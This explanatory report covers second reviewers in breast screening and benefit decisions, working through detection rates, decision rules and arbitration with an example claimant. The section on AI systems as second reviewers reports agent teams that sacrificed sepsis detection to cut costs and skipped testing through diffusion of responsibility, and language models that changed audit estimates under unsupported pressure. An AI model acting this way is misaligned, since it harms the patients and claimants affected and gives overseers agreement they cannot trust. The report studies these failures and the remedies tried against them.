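| Informed experiment: pair | 67% | 16.0 | 4.3 |

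The detection rates for the informed experiment cover only the last 80 images, where everyone had the same nine targets to find.

Members of the blinded pairs found 50% and 46% of the targets individually. If their misses had been independent, the pairs would have found 73% together. They found 71%, so partners missed the same targets only slightly more often than expected by chance. The partners were strangers who never communicated, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. Colleagues who share an office and a rulebook may well miss more of the same targets.

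In the informed experiment, the second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first inspectors. Compared with people working alone, they did not spend significantly less time, and they found about as many unmarked targets. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload explains why the second checkers in the 2022 study let their effort drop and these did not. First inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks, spent somewhat longer on each image than people working alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. An informed check may therefore make the first reviewer more careful and the second less so. The two pairs took about the same total time and found about the same share of targets.

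The scripted partner never wrongly marked an F, so the experiment does not show whether second inspectors would have accepted a wrong mark. In a benefit office, that error would cost Oakes his rent money.

Second checkers seem to relax most when the first reviewer has proved reliable. Cymek cites an experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reviewer had been highly reliable, but not if that reviewer had been less reliable. In another experiment, telling second inspectors that their partner was very experienced had no such effect, perhaps because they could see that the partner was finding only 66% of the flaws. An accurate system or a respected officer may therefore be the hardest to check, since the reviewer rarely finds anything to correct.

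Field evidence from breast screening in the Netherlands modestly favours blinding. Cymek summarises a study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues in which blinded second reading detected slightly more cancers than informed reading but also produced slightly more false alarms. That trade-off suits a programme whose priority is to avoid missing cancers. An office whose priority is to avoid wrongful refusals would need to know whether blinding also helps a panel to clear people.

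### Second readers who know that a machine read first

A second reader may treat an AI system's findings differently from a colleague's. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this on mammograms from 220 women with 95 cancers between them. Either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists read each case first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases with the boxes on the screen and could accept, dismiss or add to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the first reader was the AI system or a radiologist and, separately, whether the second reader knew which.

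The second readers corrected the first reader's errors in 13.6% of readings when they did not know who had read first, and in 19.1% when they did. Across all 1,760 second readings, counting each breast separately, they corrected 20 of 52 missed cancers and 193 of 394 false alarms. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found and added 55 false alarms. According to the abstract, the rise in corrections came from learning that the first reader was AI, but according to the results section, the second readers learned the first reader's identity, which could also be a radiologist. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise is specific to AI.

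The abstract's figures for AI accuracy, a sensitivity of 85.2% and a specificity of 79.5%, are also easy to misread, because the results section shows that they describe the final decision when AI had read first. On its own, the AI system had a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 71.5%, while the radiologists who read first averaged 84.3% and 84.5%. When a radiologist read first, the final decision had a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 83.6%, so the second readers only partly made up for the AI system's lower accuracy.

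Yet the second readers did look harder at the AI system's work. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from AI. Most of this advantage came from clearing false alarms. The radiologists cleared 63% of the AI system's false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. The AI system had found all 13 of the cancers that they wrongly dismissed. They knew the source in seven of these cases and not in the other six, so scepticism about the AI system led to missed cancers with or without disclosure.

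Humans and AI can also make useful pairs because they miss different things. The AI system missed eight of the 95 cancers, seven of them masses. Fifteen were missed by at least one of the five radiologists, including four that appeared as asymmetries or patches of increased density, a type the AI system never missed. These numbers are small, but differences like this lower ρ, whereas extra effort by a second reader with the same blind spots would not.

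The study's rates are a poor guide to ordinary screening. Cancer was far more common than in a screening population, which may have kept readers unusually alert, and they had no earlier mammograms for comparison. They had also been given a summary of the AI system's accuracy and typical mistakes, so when they knew that AI had read first, they had some idea which errors to expect. A label saying only that AI had read first might influence readers less. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that sells the system.

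### Second opinions that only advise

A decision-maker who receives a second opinion has to decide which adviser to believe. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three online experiments on this choice, with 428, 516 and 336 participants. They judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI system. In the first experiment, the system was correct on 15 of the 20 reviews, and some participants also saw another person's opinion on each review.

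Lu and colleagues measured over-reliance, the share of wrong AI recommendations that people accepted, and under-reliance, the share of correct ones that they rejected. Second opinions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. People also took longer to decide and became more confident in their correct decisions. The second experiment gave similar results whether the second opinion was labelled as coming from a person or from another AI system.

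The quality of the second opinions helps to explain why accuracy did not improve. One group of advisers agreed with the AI system on only about 30% of the reviews, or 6 of the 20. The system was wrong about only five, so an adviser with that rate of agreement must have disagreed with it on at least nine reviews where it was right, and could have been right about at most 11 of the 20. An unreliable second opinion can lead someone to reject a good recommendation as easily as a bad one. In a benefit office, a weak advisory panel might save some honest claimants from refusal but persuade the manager to refuse others whom the system had correctly cleared.

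In the third experiment, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who did so at least once relied less on wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones, but only when the second adviser agreed with the AI system fairly often. This is weak support for letting a first reviewer request a second opinion, because people who ask for advice may differ from those who do not, and the option brought no such benefit when all participants were counted.

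In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from AI systems on 50 predictions about income, reoffending or dating. Participants answered before and after seeing the advice. Every AI adviser was right 70% of the time. Final decisions were more accurate with three advisers than with one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating, but not significantly more accurate on reoffending. Five advisers gave no further benefit.

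Agreement among the advisers strongly influenced people even when the advisers were wrong. On the income task, people who had first answered correctly kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three AI advisers contradicted them, compared with 60% when one of the three dissented. The same pattern appeared on the reoffending (42% against 75%) and dating (32% against 65%) tasks. Unanimity also made people more willing to switch to correct advice, so a dissenting adviser does not always help. When five advisers split three to two, people's answers did not improve.

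The advisers were versions of one statistical model built from the same 500 training cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts would be. A manager faces the same difficulty when the system, the officer and the panel all recommend refusal. If the officer followed the score and the panel followed the officer, the three recommendations provide little more evidence than one would.

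### A fresh review or a check of the reasons

So far the second reviewer has mostly repeated the first reviewer's task. A second reviewer could instead check whether the first reviewer's reasons support the conclusion. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, argue for this approach in scientific publishing. They want a second person to test the clarity, evidence and interpretation of a consequential judgement before it can influence the decision. They doubt that adding more full reviews is enough, because each extra reviewer may apply different standards and a single badly supported opinion can still sway the result. They propose this way of organising review but present no experiment showing that it works.

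When time is short, a panel can find more wrongful refusals by checking the reasons for every refusal than by reviewing a sample of claims afresh. Suppose Oakes's office proposes 200 refusals a week, 40 of them wrongful, and the panel has 2,000 minutes. A fresh review takes 40 minutes and finds 70% of wrongful refusals, while a check of the reasons takes 10 minutes and finds 30%. With fresh reviews, the panel can cover 50 randomly chosen claims, which contain ten wrongful refusals on average, and find seven. By checking reasons, it can cover all 200 and find 12. If it had time to review every refusal afresh, it would find 28. These rates are invented, and an office would have to measure its own.

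The two methods also miss different errors. The officer in Oakes's case might write that Oakes declared £900 and that tax records show £1,450 for one month. Both facts are true, so a panel that only compares the reasons with the records will approve the refusal. A panel that also asks whether the facts justify a refusal will ask where the extra £550 came from. Even that panel depends on what the officer mentioned. If the file contained a letter from the warehouse that the officer never opened, only a fresh review would be likely to find it.

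A fresh review can also miss an error when both reviewers follow the same bad rule. If the office's guidance wrongly told staff to treat holiday pay as regular income, a panel that read the file from the beginning would reach the same conclusion as the officer. Written reasons at least show the rule to someone who might question it.

An office can combine the methods by having the panel record a provisional view from the payslips and the form before it opens the score and the officer's reasons. This takes at least as much work as a fresh review. It preserves evidence of what the panel thought independently, but the panel may still abandon a correct view. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants gave up correct first answers when faced with unanimous advice. The record should therefore include the provisional view and the reason for any change. If the office has time for only a few full reviews, it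 could keep them for the refusals that would do the most harm and check the reasons for the rest.

### AI systems as second reviewers

An AI system used as the second body can reread every file at little cost, but repeating the review does not make its errors independent. The language models that Saketos and colleagues tested sometimes gave the same wrong answer all 20 times. In the formula, ρ might be close to 1 for two copies of the same model. If ρ is 0.9, two reviewers who each find 70% of errors would find only 72% between them.

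A model from another developer may have different weaknesses, but developers often use similar training material and methods, so the office should measure how much the models' errors overlap, using past claims with verified outcomes or planted test cases. Suppose each model misses 30 of 100 known wrongful refusals, and 20 of those misses are shared. If the models were independent, we would expect only nine shared misses. Rearranging the formula gives ρ = (0.20 − 0.09)/0.21, or about 0.52, so the second model adds roughly half of what an independent one would. The result applies only to the kind of claim tested, because two models that differ on simple arithmetic may still misunderstand the same benefit rule.

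Besides sharing errors, AI systems working in teams can leave problems for each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, and the researchers chose these figures so that no program could do both.

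Teams often sacrificed safety to cut costs. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than with a single agent running on the same model. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and five points or less with two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a good result on one task did not predict a good result on another.

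Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each piece of work before the programmer could finish it, which amounts to concurrence. They tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everyone. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap with the single agent.

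The main explanation on the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less on the news task. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Either one alone helped less consistently.

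A benefit office could create the same problem by having one AI agent check identity, another check income and a third calculate the award. Each might correctly approve its own part while none investigates why a warehouse worker's pay rose for a single month. Adding an approval step to each part would still leave no one responsible for investigating that. One reviewer, human or AI, needs responsibility for the whole claim and the power to reopen any part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested software and consulting tasks on one company's models, so applying their results to benefit claims is an inference.

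Agreement can also be misleading when an AI system makes the first assessment and someone else challenges it. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, gave language models the role of a senior associate at an audit firm. Each estimated an item in a company's accounts, such as the allowance for customers' unpaid bills, and then received a message that called the estimate too high or too low but gave no new evidence. The sender was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's finance chief. The experiment used 9,050 challenges and control messages across 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

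Compared with a neutral request to confirm the estimate, the partner's unsupported objection changed the average estimate significantly in nine of the 12 settings. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's objections each did so in seven. The client's finance chief had much less influence, especially when pushing towards the company's own figure. The effect also varied greatly between models. Under the partner's challenge, GPT-6 Astra's estimate hardly moved, while the estimate from Gemma 4 with reasoning switched on moved about two-thirds of the distance between the company's figure and the audit team's.

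The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 changed their estimates almost only when the challenger called for a more cautious one, while several other models changed theirs in both directions. In a benefit office, a model with a one-sided tendency might accept a panel's call for refusal and resist its call for payment, or the reverse, depending on which outcome it treated as cautious. Before relying on the model, the office could test for this by challenging both correct recommendations to pay and correct recommendations to refuse.

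If a panel objects and the system then changes its recommendation, the office may record that the two agree, even though the system has only deferred to the panel. Wang recommends that an AI system's judgement change only in response to new evidence, and that organisations decide deliberately who may challenge it. In Oakes's case, the payslip showing £550 of holiday pay would be a reason to change the recommendation, but a message in which the panel said only that the score looked too high would not be.

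## What happens when the reviewers disagree

Suppose the panel points to the payslip showing £550 of holiday pay and the case officer still wants to refuse Oakes's claim. Both have read the same file, and they may still disagree when his rent is due, even after more discussion. The office needs a rule for deciding such cases.

### Four decision rules

In the rules below, flagging a case means marking it for action, which is a refusal in the benefit office and further tests in a screening programme.

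| Rule | Default outcome when the reviewers disagree | Whom the default favours |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The decision-maker's own choice stands | Whichever side the decision-maker already leaned towards, often the first reviewer's |
| Either reviewer can flag | Action goes ahead | People whom a miss would harm, such as a patient with an early cancer |
| Both must agree | No action | People whom a wrongful action would harm, such as an honest claimant |
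| A third party arbitrates | The arbitrator's ruling, with an interim outcome until it comes | Depends on the arbitrator's standards and on the interim outcome |

Experts often turn down advice they are free to ignore. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a German study, includes 260,739 examinations in which an AI system could alert radiologists to suspicious mammograms. The system displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and as a result 541 women had further tests and 204 were diagnosed with cancer. Radiologists did not accept the other 1,156, and only later follow-up of those women could show how many had cancer.

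Under arbitration, the interim outcome can matter as much as the ruling. If the office withholds payment until the arbitrator rules, and the ruling takes a long time, Oakes may lose his home even if he eventually wins.

The "both must agree" rule also has to specify what the reviewers must agree on. If the office needs both reviewers' agreement to refuse a claim, one reviewer's objection is enough to get Oakes paid. If it needs their agreement to pay, either reviewer can stop his payment, which is the same as the "either can flag" rule.

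### Two reviewers and 1,000 cases

Two reviewers could independently judge every claim in the earlier set of 1,000, of which 100 are misstated. If each matched the system's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90, each alone would find 80 misstated claims and raise 90 false alarms.

If either reviewer can flag a claim, a misstated claim escapes only when both miss it. The chance of that is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so the pair finds 96 of the 100 misstated claims. But a correct claim gets through only when both pass it, and the chance of that is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The other 19% of the 900 correct claims, or 171, become false alarms.

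If both reviewers must agree to flag a claim, they find 64 of the 100 misstated claims (0.80 × 0.80 = 64%). False alarms fall to 9 of the 900 correct claims (0.10 × 0.10 = 1%).

| Rule | Misstatements found | Misstatements missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| Either can flag | 96 | 4 | 171 | 36% |
| Both must agree | 64 | 36 | 9 | 88% |

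The reviewers agree on 806 of the claims, so the choice between the two joint rules affects only the other 194. Of these, 32 are misstated and 162 are correct. Letting either reviewer flag a claim, rather than requiring both to, therefore adds about five false alarms for each extra misstatement found. It is the better rule only if missing a misstatement does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm.

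At the costs used earlier for Oakes's office, 1,000 for a wrongful refusal and 400 for a missed misstatement, requiring both reviewers to agree to a refusal is clearly the best rule. Errors then cost 23,400 in total, compared with 98,000 with a single reviewer and 172,600 when either can refuse. Concurrence protects honest claimants because two people have to make the same mistake before a claimant loses money. The protection is weaker when the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, since the results of both joint rules are then closer to those of a single reviewer.

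Now suppose the 1,000 cases are mammograms, 100 of them from women with cancer, and that missing a cancer does 20 times the harm of calling a healthy woman back. If each unnecessary callback counts as 1 unit of harm, the errors add up to 251 units when either reader can call a woman back, 490 with one reader and 729 when both must agree. In this example, requiring concurrence would do more harm than having no second reader.

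This problem also occurs in practice. In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022) reports that for 23% of the cancers found at screening, one of the two had scored the mammogram as negative. If the programme had acted only when both radiologists were suspicious, it would have missed those cancers at that screening.

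Requiring both reviewers to agree, which protects people from wrongful refusals, also creates less work than letting either one flag a claim, which protects them from misses. If both must agree, the second reviewer needs to read only the 170 claims that the first one flagged. If either can flag a claim, the second reviewer has to read the 830 that the first one passed, almost five times as many.

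### What an arbitrator adds

Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening than in the example. With 10 cancers among 1,000 women and the same two readers, calling back every woman flagged by either reader would mean about 56 extra callbacks for every extra cancer found. Few programmes would accept that, but requiring both readers to agree would miss about a third of the cancers. Arbitration lets a programme call back some of the disputed cases rather than all or none of them.

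If the 194 disputed claims go to an arbitrator who is as accurate as the reviewers and independent of both, the arbitrator upholds about 26 of the 32 correct flags and 16 of the 162 false ones. Together with the claims that both reviewers flagged, this makes 90 misstatements found and 25 false alarms, so the process finds more misstatements than a single reviewer and raises fewer false alarms. The estimate is optimistic, because claims that two reviewers disagree on are probably harder than average for a third.

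If the arbitrator rules on all 267 flagged claims, including those on which the reviewers agreed, the office finds only 77 misstatements and raises 17 false alarms. The extra review removes some false alarms, but it also lets the arbitrator overturn flags that two people got right.

English screening services may choose either version. The national guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), lets them arbitrate when the two readers disagree and also when both report an abnormality, for instance if a service calls back too many women. The arbitrator may be a third reader or a small panel. The guidance notes that an arbitrator cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading. The arbitrator doesn't see the cases that both readers passed as normal, just as Oakes's panel could not find misstatements in claims it never saw.

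*Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) covers two years at one unit in Northern Ireland, during which readers disagreed about 815 women. The consensus meetings called back 312 of them and found 40 cancers. Requiring both readers to agree before calling a woman back would have missed those cancers, while letting either reader make the decision would have called back another 503 women.

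In the Norwegian study, women whose mammograms a panel had discussed and then cleared had higher odds of a later cancer than women whom both radiologists had cleared. The first radiologist's suspicion was therefore still somewhat informative, even after the panel had rejected it.

### AI as the second reader at two NHS centres

In the UK, two people normally read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined what would happen if an AI system made by Google replaced the second reader. Panels arbitrated between the person and the AI on a large scale. Several of the authors work for Google, and the National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public body, paid for the study.

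The researchers started with the records of 50,000 women from two London centres. They excluded 4,398, nearly all because the AI system could not process their images, for example when a woman had breast implants. That left 45,602. The human arm used the two readers' original decisions about each woman. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI system's.

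Centre 1 arbitrated only when the two readers disagreed about recalling a woman, while centre 2 arbitrated whenever either reader wanted to recall her. Old records could not show how a panel would have responded to the AI system, so 22 accredited readers, working in pairs, carried out all 8,732 arbitrations afresh.

Each pair first looked at the woman's current mammograms and any from her previous screening, then at the earlier opinions. In the human arm these were both readers' notes, and in the AI arm they were the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI system had drawn around suspicious areas. The boxes came without a score. The pair had to reach a joint decision, which had no effect on the woman's care. Only one of the 22 had used AI before, though all had watched a short video about the system and studied 100 example cases.

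Because the mammograms were several years old, the researchers knew which 723 women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Doctors had found 352 of the cancers at the original screening, 136 between screenings (known as interval cancers), and 235 at the next screening round. The original screening had missed all 371 later cancers, so any sensitivity figure that counts them will look low.

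After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The AI arm was non-inferior, which means the researchers could rule out that it was worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case five percentage points. That margin is generous for specificity, because it would have allowed more than 2,200 extra recalls among the 44,879 women without cancer. The AI arm had slightly fewer of these recalls than the human arm.

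The AI system halved the number of ordinary readings but gave the panels more to do.

| | Centre 1: human arm | Centre 1: AI arm | Centre 2: human arm | Centre 2: AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second readings by people | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |
| Change in arbitrations | | +142% | | +22% |

The increase was much steeper at centre 1, which had been arbitrating few cases. Centre 2 already reviewed every flag, so its panels had a large caseload before the AI system added to it.

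Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. On the same assumption, their own counts seem to give a fall of 34%. The human arm needs the equivalent of 91,204 + 5 × 3,449 = 108,449 single readings, and the AI arm 45,602 + 5 × 5,283 = 72,017. This calculation leaves out the excluded women, who would still need two human readers.

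### Cancers flagged early and then dismissed

The two arms had similar final accuracy but differed greatly before arbitration, when a woman counted as flagged if either reader wanted to recall her.

| | Human arm: before | Human arm: after | AI arm: before | AI arm: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
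| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 124 of the 371 women with later cancers, compared with about 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, the totals were about 31 and 21, so the AI arm's lead fell from 73 women to ten. The arbitration panels in the AI arm also spared nearly 3,900 women without cancer an unnecessary recall.

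In 93 cases the AI system flagged a woman with cancer but the pair decided not to recall her. Thirteen of these women had cancers that the original screening had found, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers.

In the view of Xi and Golden (2026) of Google Research, the panels rejected early diagnoses. Their paper, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, says the panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI system in these 93 cases. Some evidence supports this view. Experts had recorded the position of the cancer for 84 of the women, and the AI system had boxed it in at least one view for 44 of them. For 24 of those 44, it had drawn no other box that could have distracted the pair.

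A Swedish trial suggests that panels are more skeptical of AI systems than of colleagues. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports on 54,991 women whose mammograms were each read by two radiologists and an AI system. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
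|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI system only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists, but not the AI system | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| One radiologist and the AI system | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

Discussions of a flag from one radiologist alone led to a recall three times as often as discussions of a flag from the AI system alone, but found fewer than half as many cancers. When two radiologists flagged a scan and the AI system did not, more than half of the women came back for tests, and only nine of the 360 had cancer. In these cases, the radiologists seem to have given too much weight to agreement between colleagues.

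It is less clear that the panel gave too little weight to the AI system. If a panel recalls only the most convincing 5% of the women a machine flags, a high share of those recalled should have cancer, even if the panel was right to dismiss nearly all the rest. The way to find out is to count how many of the dismissed women later develop cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the investigators planned to do this once enough time had passed.

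Warren and colleagues' result could also mean that the panels mostly made reasonable decisions with the evidence they had. In 36 of the 84 women, the AI system had drawn its box in the wrong place. A pair who saw healthy tissue in such a box judged the box correctly, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere. Another four women had more than one cancer, and the system had marked one and missed another.

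The same thing could happen in a benefit office. Suppose the system flags a claim because one month's pay was unusually high, the panel finds that the extra was holiday pay, and the office pays the claim. A year later, the office discovers that the claimant had an undeclared second job. A statistician would record that the panel overruled a correct flag, although the flag did not help the panel find the second job.

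Even when an AI system marks the right place, the mark may not help the panel much. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (2024) examined 120 interval cancers in Norway to which an AI system had given its highest risk score. The system had correctly located 93 of them. When radiologists re-read the screening mammograms knowing where the cancer was, they judged that 37 of those 93 showed no sign of it and another 31 showed only a faint, non-specific sign. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, report a similar pattern in a Swiss programme, where radiologists looked back at the screening mammograms from 119 interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 82. A panel that does not know the outcome can hardly do better. The AI system may be detecting something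 that people cannot see, but the panel cannot tell such a mark from the many false ones.

The 93 women whose cases the London panels dismissed had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Most (75%) also had earlier mammograms, against about half of all women in the AI arm's arbitrations. Unlike the AI system, the panels could compare the old images with the new ones. If nothing had changed in three years, they had a sensible reason to send the woman home, but in these cases that was sometimes the wrong decision.

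A recall does not guarantee a diagnosis either. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* includes women whom doctors recalled and cleared before they were later diagnosed with cancer. The same might have happened to some of the 93 women in London, especially if the tests had focused on the wrong part of the breast.

The panels also made far more correct dismissals than wrong ones. They overruled the AI system on 2,307 women without cancer, and only about 4% of the AI recalls they rejected were for women with cancer. Accepting all of these recalls would have brought back 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer, compared with four in the AI arm as it stood.

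On balance, the second reading explains more of the 93 cases, but not all of them. The cases most likely to be real mistakes are those of the 24 women with a single correct mark and the 13 whose cancers the original screening had found. Distrust of AI does not fully explain those 13, since two competent panels can disagree about the same woman even without AI. In the human arm, which used no AI, the new pairs dismissed about 26 cancers that the original screening had caught.

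The panels' standards may also have limited what any second reader could add. The two centres recalled between 3.7% and 4.3% of women in both arms, whatever mixture of cases the panels received. If a panel has a settled idea of how suspicious a mammogram must look to justify recall, a more sensitive reader will send it more cases without greatly changing how many women it recalls. To find cancers earlier, a programme would then have to change the panel's standard or give the panel better evidence.

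### How review work moves to the panel

Estimates that leave out the panel's decisions can considerably overstate the benefit of AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same Google system on the records of 115,973 women from five NHS services, including the two London ones. They calculated that replacing the second reader with it would raise cancer detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. These figures come from a model in which no panel ruled on the AI system's flags. When Warren and colleagues used real panels, detection rose from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

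The workload estimates are closer together. Kelly and colleagues found that human readings before arbitration would fall by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitrations would rise by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Counting each arbitration as five readings, they estimated that total time would fall by 32.1%. Some of the extra disagreement probably arises because the AI system reads independently, whereas at four of the five services the human second reader could see the first reader's decision, which makes agreement easier.

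The hours saved and the hours added may fall to different staff. Kelly and colleagues note that some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. When two advanced radiographers have done the first readings, the national guidance also requires a third reader who arbitrates alone to work at consultant level. A service could save many hours of radiographers' time and still run short of consultants, who are scarcer.

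The assumption that one arbitration takes as long as five readings is also questionable. It comes from an older British study in which an arbitration took 132 seconds and a single reading took 25. At a screening centre in Aberdeen, ordinary readings average 30 to 60 seconds and arbitrations 60 to 120, a ratio of about two. At that ratio, the saving in Warren and colleagues' study would be about 43%. If each arbitration took as long as ten readings, the saving would be about 22%.

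The Aberdeen figures come from the GEMINI study of 10,889 women, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). The study used a different AI system, Mia, and some of its authors are affiliated with the companies behind that system. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI system's result, and a third settled disagreements. If the final decision was not to recall a woman but the AI system had flagged her mammograms, two or three senior readers looked at them again with the suspicious areas marked.

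The AI system sent 1,345 women to this extra review. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers. A reader had already dismissed four of the 11 in ordinary arbitration. This supports the view that panels sometimes wrongly reject a suspicion, and shows that a second look with the suspicious area marked can correct the mistake.

The senior readers finished 63% of the extra reviews within 30 seconds and recalled fewer than 1% of those women. When reviews took one to two minutes, they recalled about 17%. Three of the 11 cancers were found in women recalled after reviews of under 30 seconds. Over half of the dismissals were made because the mammograms showed no notable change from earlier ones, and another 30% because the features looked harmless.

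GEMINI also shows that a bigger panel saves less work. The researchers simulated a workflow in which the AI system replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that no recall was needed. This alone would cut the number of human readings by 37%. Adding the extra reviews would raise cancer detection by 10.4% compared with ordinary double reading.

| Arbiters at each extra review | Fall in human readings |
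|---|---|
| One | 31% |
| Two | 25% |
| Three | 19% |

Each arbiter adds 1,345 readings, or about 6% of the original workload. If the pattern continued, a panel of six would cancel almost all of the saving in readings. The calculation counts readings but ignores how long they take, so it overstates the work involved in reviews that last a few seconds. It also assumes first readers would work just as carefully if they knew an AI system was the only other check.

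A service can save time by reducing the panel or by sending it fewer cases. With a stricter threshold, the AI system in Aberdeen would have triggered 896 extra reviews instead of 1,345, and the senior readers would have recalled 45 women instead of 55 and found 10 cancers instead of 11. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) describes a Hungarian service that raised its threshold before full use because its capacity was limited, and the share of women sent for extra review fell from 11.2% to 7.4%. Over the whole project, the extra reviews found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more recalls.

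A threshold that gives the panel a manageable number of cases one year may give it too many later. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system in the background at two London services in 2023 and 2024, using thresholds based on data from 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer X-ray machines were probably one cause of the high initial rates. In the older records, the system had flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. If the system's flags had counted, the panels would have had to review the extra cases until somebody noticed the increase.

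### Alternatives to a yes-or-no ruling

Warren and colleagues suggest giving panels better evidence. The AI system could compare new mammograms with old ones, draw fewer false boxes, identify the type of abnormality and attach a confidence value to each box. Readers could also get feedback on which dismissed flags turned out to be cancer. Their study did not test any of these changes, and confidence values would help only if they were well calibrated.

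They also mention two changes to the decision rule. Women whom the AI system flagged with high confidence could go straight to further tests, without a panel that might overrule the system. This would let one reader decide a narrow group of cases, and it would be worth the extra recalls only if the system's most confident flags were right often enough. The other change is to offer some women an earlier screening or a different kind of scan. A panel that sees nothing wrong but cannot explain the AI system's flag would then have a third option besides recalling the woman now or waiting three years.

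A benefit office can do something similar by paying a doubtful claim and checking the next month's payslip. Oakes would keep his home while the office found out whether his higher pay was a one-off. This works only where waiting does little harm and new evidence is likely to arrive soon. Waiting is riskier with a suspected cancer, which may grow in the meantime.

A much larger British trial, called EDITH, has now begun. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* (2026) announced the first invitations, at a hospital in Cambridge. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, AI will look for cancers after a human reader in one group, and will sort women by risk before a person reads the images in another. Human arbitration will settle the final decisions in both groups. The University of Warwick gives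 the planned size as 660,000 women and says researchers will follow them for a further four years, long enough to learn which women developed cancer after the panels sent them home.

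## Who answers for the decision

Suppose the panel had agreed with the case officer and Oakes had lost his housing benefit. If he asked why, the officer could say that a panel approved the refusal, the panel could say that it relied on the officer's account of the file, and the manager could say that two reviews had recommended it. All three answers could be true, and Oakes would still not know why a single payment of holiday pay should cost him his rent money.

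### A duty to explain

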